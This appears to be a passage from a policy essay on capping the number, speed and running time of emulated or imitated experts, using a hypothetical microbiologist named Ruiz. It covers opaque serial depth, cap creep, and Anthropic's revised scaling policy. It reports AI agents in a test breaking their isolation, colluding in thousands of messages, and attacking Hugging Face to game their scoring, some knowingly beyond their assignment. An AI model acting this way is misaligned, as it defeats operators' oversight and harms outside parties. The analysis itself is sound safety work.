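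A learned imitator has no such clock. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, language models predict one piece of text after another, and these pieces have no strict order in time. The model has to infer when someone wrote a text, just as it infers everything else about the world. Two consecutive sentences in a diary may describe days a year apart, yet the model uses about as much computation to predict one as the other. An operator who asks for the paper that Ruiz would publish after a year of research may get it in minutes, without the machine having run through a year of research.

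A setting labelled "ten minutes" would mean little until someone compared the imitator's answers with those of people who had thought for ten minutes.

### Why length and computation are poor substitutes

The agency could limit how much an imitator writes, but the length of an answer says little about the thinking it represents. The times in this table are guesses:

| Request | Length of answer | Time Ruiz might need |
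|---|---|---|
| Type up a recorded meeting | 5,000 words | 2 hours |
| Review the laboratory plans | 5,000 words | 1 week |
| Report the results of a year's research | 5,000 words | 1 year |
| Say whether the finished design is safe | 1 word | 1 week |

A cap of 5,000 words would allow all four requests. A cap of 1,000 would forbid the typing but still allow a one-word answer based on a week's judgement.

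Limiting computation is not much better, because newer models can do work in each step that would take a person longer. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* tested how well language models solve easy maths problems when they must answer at once, with no written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, solved half of the problems that would take a person about 3.5 minutes. That time had been doubling every nine months. If that continued for three years, a rule that allowed only instant answers would still let a model solve half of the problems that would take a person nearly an hour. The human times are rough, since Opus 4.5 estimated them.

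Models often write more reasoning when a problem is harder, and in some studies, though not all, the length of that reasoning matches the time people need. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested questions that ask for the best explanation of something. It reports that the questions that took people longer also drew more reasoning from models, after allowing for the length of the question. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found a similar match in arithmetic, whether the researchers set the model's effort to low, medium or high. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, found no general match between the length of a model's reasoning and the time people needed.

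Even a perfect correlation would only rank tasks by difficulty. To convert text into subjective time, the agency would need a conversion rate, such as 500 words of reasoning per minute of Ruiz's thought. It would have to measure that rate again for every model and kind of work.

### What the agency could count instead

The most direct method is to count the time that Ruiz herself would need for each request. A request for a paper dated one year ahead would count as a year, even if the imitator finished it in minutes. For ordinary reviews, the agency could time human microbiologists on similar jobs. For work that nobody has ever done, the agency would have to guess, and it should not rely on the imitator's estimate.

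The work of AI systems and people can also be compared by what it costs. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, proposed an "expenditure horizon", the amount of money that brings the same progress whether it is spent on an AI agent or on people. Suppose the horizon for some task is $4,000 and an expert costs $100 an hour. Then $4,000 of the agent's work would count as 40 hours of the expert's. This comparison requires a way to score progress, and a laboratory review doesn't have an obvious one.

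Researchers can also measure how much thinking a model could do without writing anything readable. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count the longest series of calculations in which each needs the result of the one before and none passes through readable text. Calculations that can happen at the same time count only once. To add eight numbers, for example, a machine can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair, which gives a depth of three. For Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google, they calculate that the hidden depth is at most:

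11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

Here T is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum length of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 11,662, and halving the length would reduce the depth by only 20. A longer text therefore doesn't let a model of this kind do much more hidden step-by-step thinking. Longer reasoning has to go through the text, where overseers can read and count it.

This depends on the model's design. If a model of the same size passed its hidden state forward after every token, the longest hidden series could run through all 131,072 rounds, or about 1.5 billion calculations. The series would have no upper bound if the model had a permanent memory that nobody could read.

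Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a more specific rule for which text counts as readable. The part of the model that produces the text must have first learned from material that people can understand, and developers must not have turned its words into a code for something else. Inspectors could apply this rule before training begins, because it depends only on the model's design, training plan and intended use. Sheffield and colleagues find that hidden depth has grown slowly in openly available models, but some proposed designs could increase it greatly.

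The agency could use hidden depth to decide which imitators to allow, but not to measure subjective time, because nobody knows how many calculations make up one of Ruiz's hours. The measure also counts text as readable even if later training has made it hard to follow. An imitator that had been trained on thousands of papers might recall the result of a year's research with very little new thinking, but the agency would still need to count that request as a year against the limit.

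### Do separate copies stay separate?

A cap on connected copies works only if the operator can keep groups of copies apart. If the agency's 100 isolated teams of ten made contact, they could work on one problem as a single organisation of a thousand.

OpenAI had a failure of this kind in July 2026 while testing AI agents' hacking skills. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate every one. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

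The figures are approximate because METR's records left out a small part of the activity, and there was so much material that the investigators relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. But the failure was so large that small errors in the count hardly matter.

The agents were very different from faithful copies of a person. They were language models trying to get a passing score, and many had accidentally received impossible tasks, so they shared a reason to cheat. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment.

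A faithful copy of Ruiz would presumably refuse to attack a company to pass a test, and as a microbiologist she might not know how. But she might contact another copy because she was lonely or wanted a second opinion about a flaw that might kill someone, and a short message would seem harmless. The other copy would recognise her way of writing and probably trust her. A learned imitator could resemble OpenAI's agents more closely, especially if its developers had also trained it to score well on tasks.

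Copies might communicate without permission, so the agency shouldn't assume that they are isolated. It could put a harmless made-up fact in one copy's documents and check whether the fact turns up in another's report. It should also limit the total number of copies to what it could tolerate if every barrier between them failed. Limits on the notes that copies pass along a chain depend on the same barriers.

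### Ten per cent more

Suppose an agency's ten copies have worked well for a year when an urgent review comes in. An eleventh copy would add up to 10% more labour, and nobody can name a new danger it would pose. The same is true of a twelfth. If the agency raises its cap by 10% every month, it will have about 98 copies after two years and 970 after four, without ever having decided to build an organisation that large.

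Each increase looks worthwhile because the agency gets the extra work immediately, while the added risk is uncertain and falls partly on other people. A month without problems also makes the last increase appear safe, though this is weak evidence if the danger appears only when a group is large enough to do something new.

A budget set in money becomes a looser limit as computing gets cheaper. At the LessWrong memo's estimate, $400,000 an hour pays for ten brain emulations. If computing costs halved every two years, the same budget would pay for 320 of them after ten years. The agency can avoid this by writing the number of copies and their speed into the rule. But cheaper hardware would still make the rule more tempting to break, because each extra copy would cost less.

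Competition adds to the pressure. If another laboratory consultant runs a thousand fast copies and promises reviews by the next morning, the agency's clients may wonder why they should wait a week. The agency may then decide that its caution protects nobody, since clients will take their work to someone less careful.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has already changed a safety commitment for reasons like these. It published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. The policy had an escape clause, at first only for extreme emergencies. A later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about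 to reach the same level without equivalent ones.

Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the reason. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

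Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its thresholds were harder to measure than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly on safety, and the political climate favoured growth and competitiveness. One company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone.

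The company kept its safeguards and promised regular public reports on risk. It said it would still delay development if it had a significant lead but couldn't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or if all its leading competitors had strong safeguards that it hadn't matched.

Critics doubted that the old pledge had ever been a real commitment. One of them, commenting on Holden Karnofsky's LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, replied that he had always expected such policies to work by leading to regulation, and that there had been much less political will for this than he had hoped. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but decided that honesty about the constraints was better than a pledge the company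 wouldn't follow.

The pledge was about dangerous abilities, which are harder to measure than the number of brain emulations in a building. But being able to count emulations wouldn't remove the pressure from rivals. The agency could promise to keep its cap as long as its competitors kept theirs, provided each could check on the others. By the memo's estimate, a thousand brain emulations would need 20 million high-end chips, which would be hard to hide. A thousand learned imitators might need fewer chips than a single brain emulation, so a rival could hide them much more easily.

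### If Ruiz agrees with the limits

An emulated person who agrees with the limits may help keep them. Ruiz could study the rules before her scan and accept them because she understands what a thousand fast copies might do. Her copies would then start with the same view. They could refuse to launch extra copies, report messages from copies they weren't supposed to hear from, and object when an operator asked them to ignore a cap. Unlike OpenAI's agents, a copy that wanted the limits to work would have no reason to get around its isolation.

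A copy's agreement should be easier to get for limits on speed and numbers than for a limit on running time, because a runtime limit requires the copy to accept being reset. A copy running at s = 1 feels no slower to itself than one at s = 100, and it loses nothing when the agency declines to start another copy.

A copy can't see most of the settings from inside. Without an outside clock, it doesn't know how fast it is running, and it can't count copies it never meets. An operator could show it a false clock, or reset it after it complained and try again. Its agreement would be more useful if an independent inspector gave it trustworthy readings of the number of copies and their speed, and received its complaints directly. That would also give the copies a channel to the outside world, so the inspector would have to watch for attempts to misuse that channel.

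Ruiz might also change her mind for good reasons. During an outbreak, a copy could sincerely ask for a hundred more copies because people were dying. The agency would then have to decide whether to trust the judgement of the person whose influence the cap was meant to restrict. If the copy could raise the cap itself, the cap would last only as long as Ruiz agreed with it.
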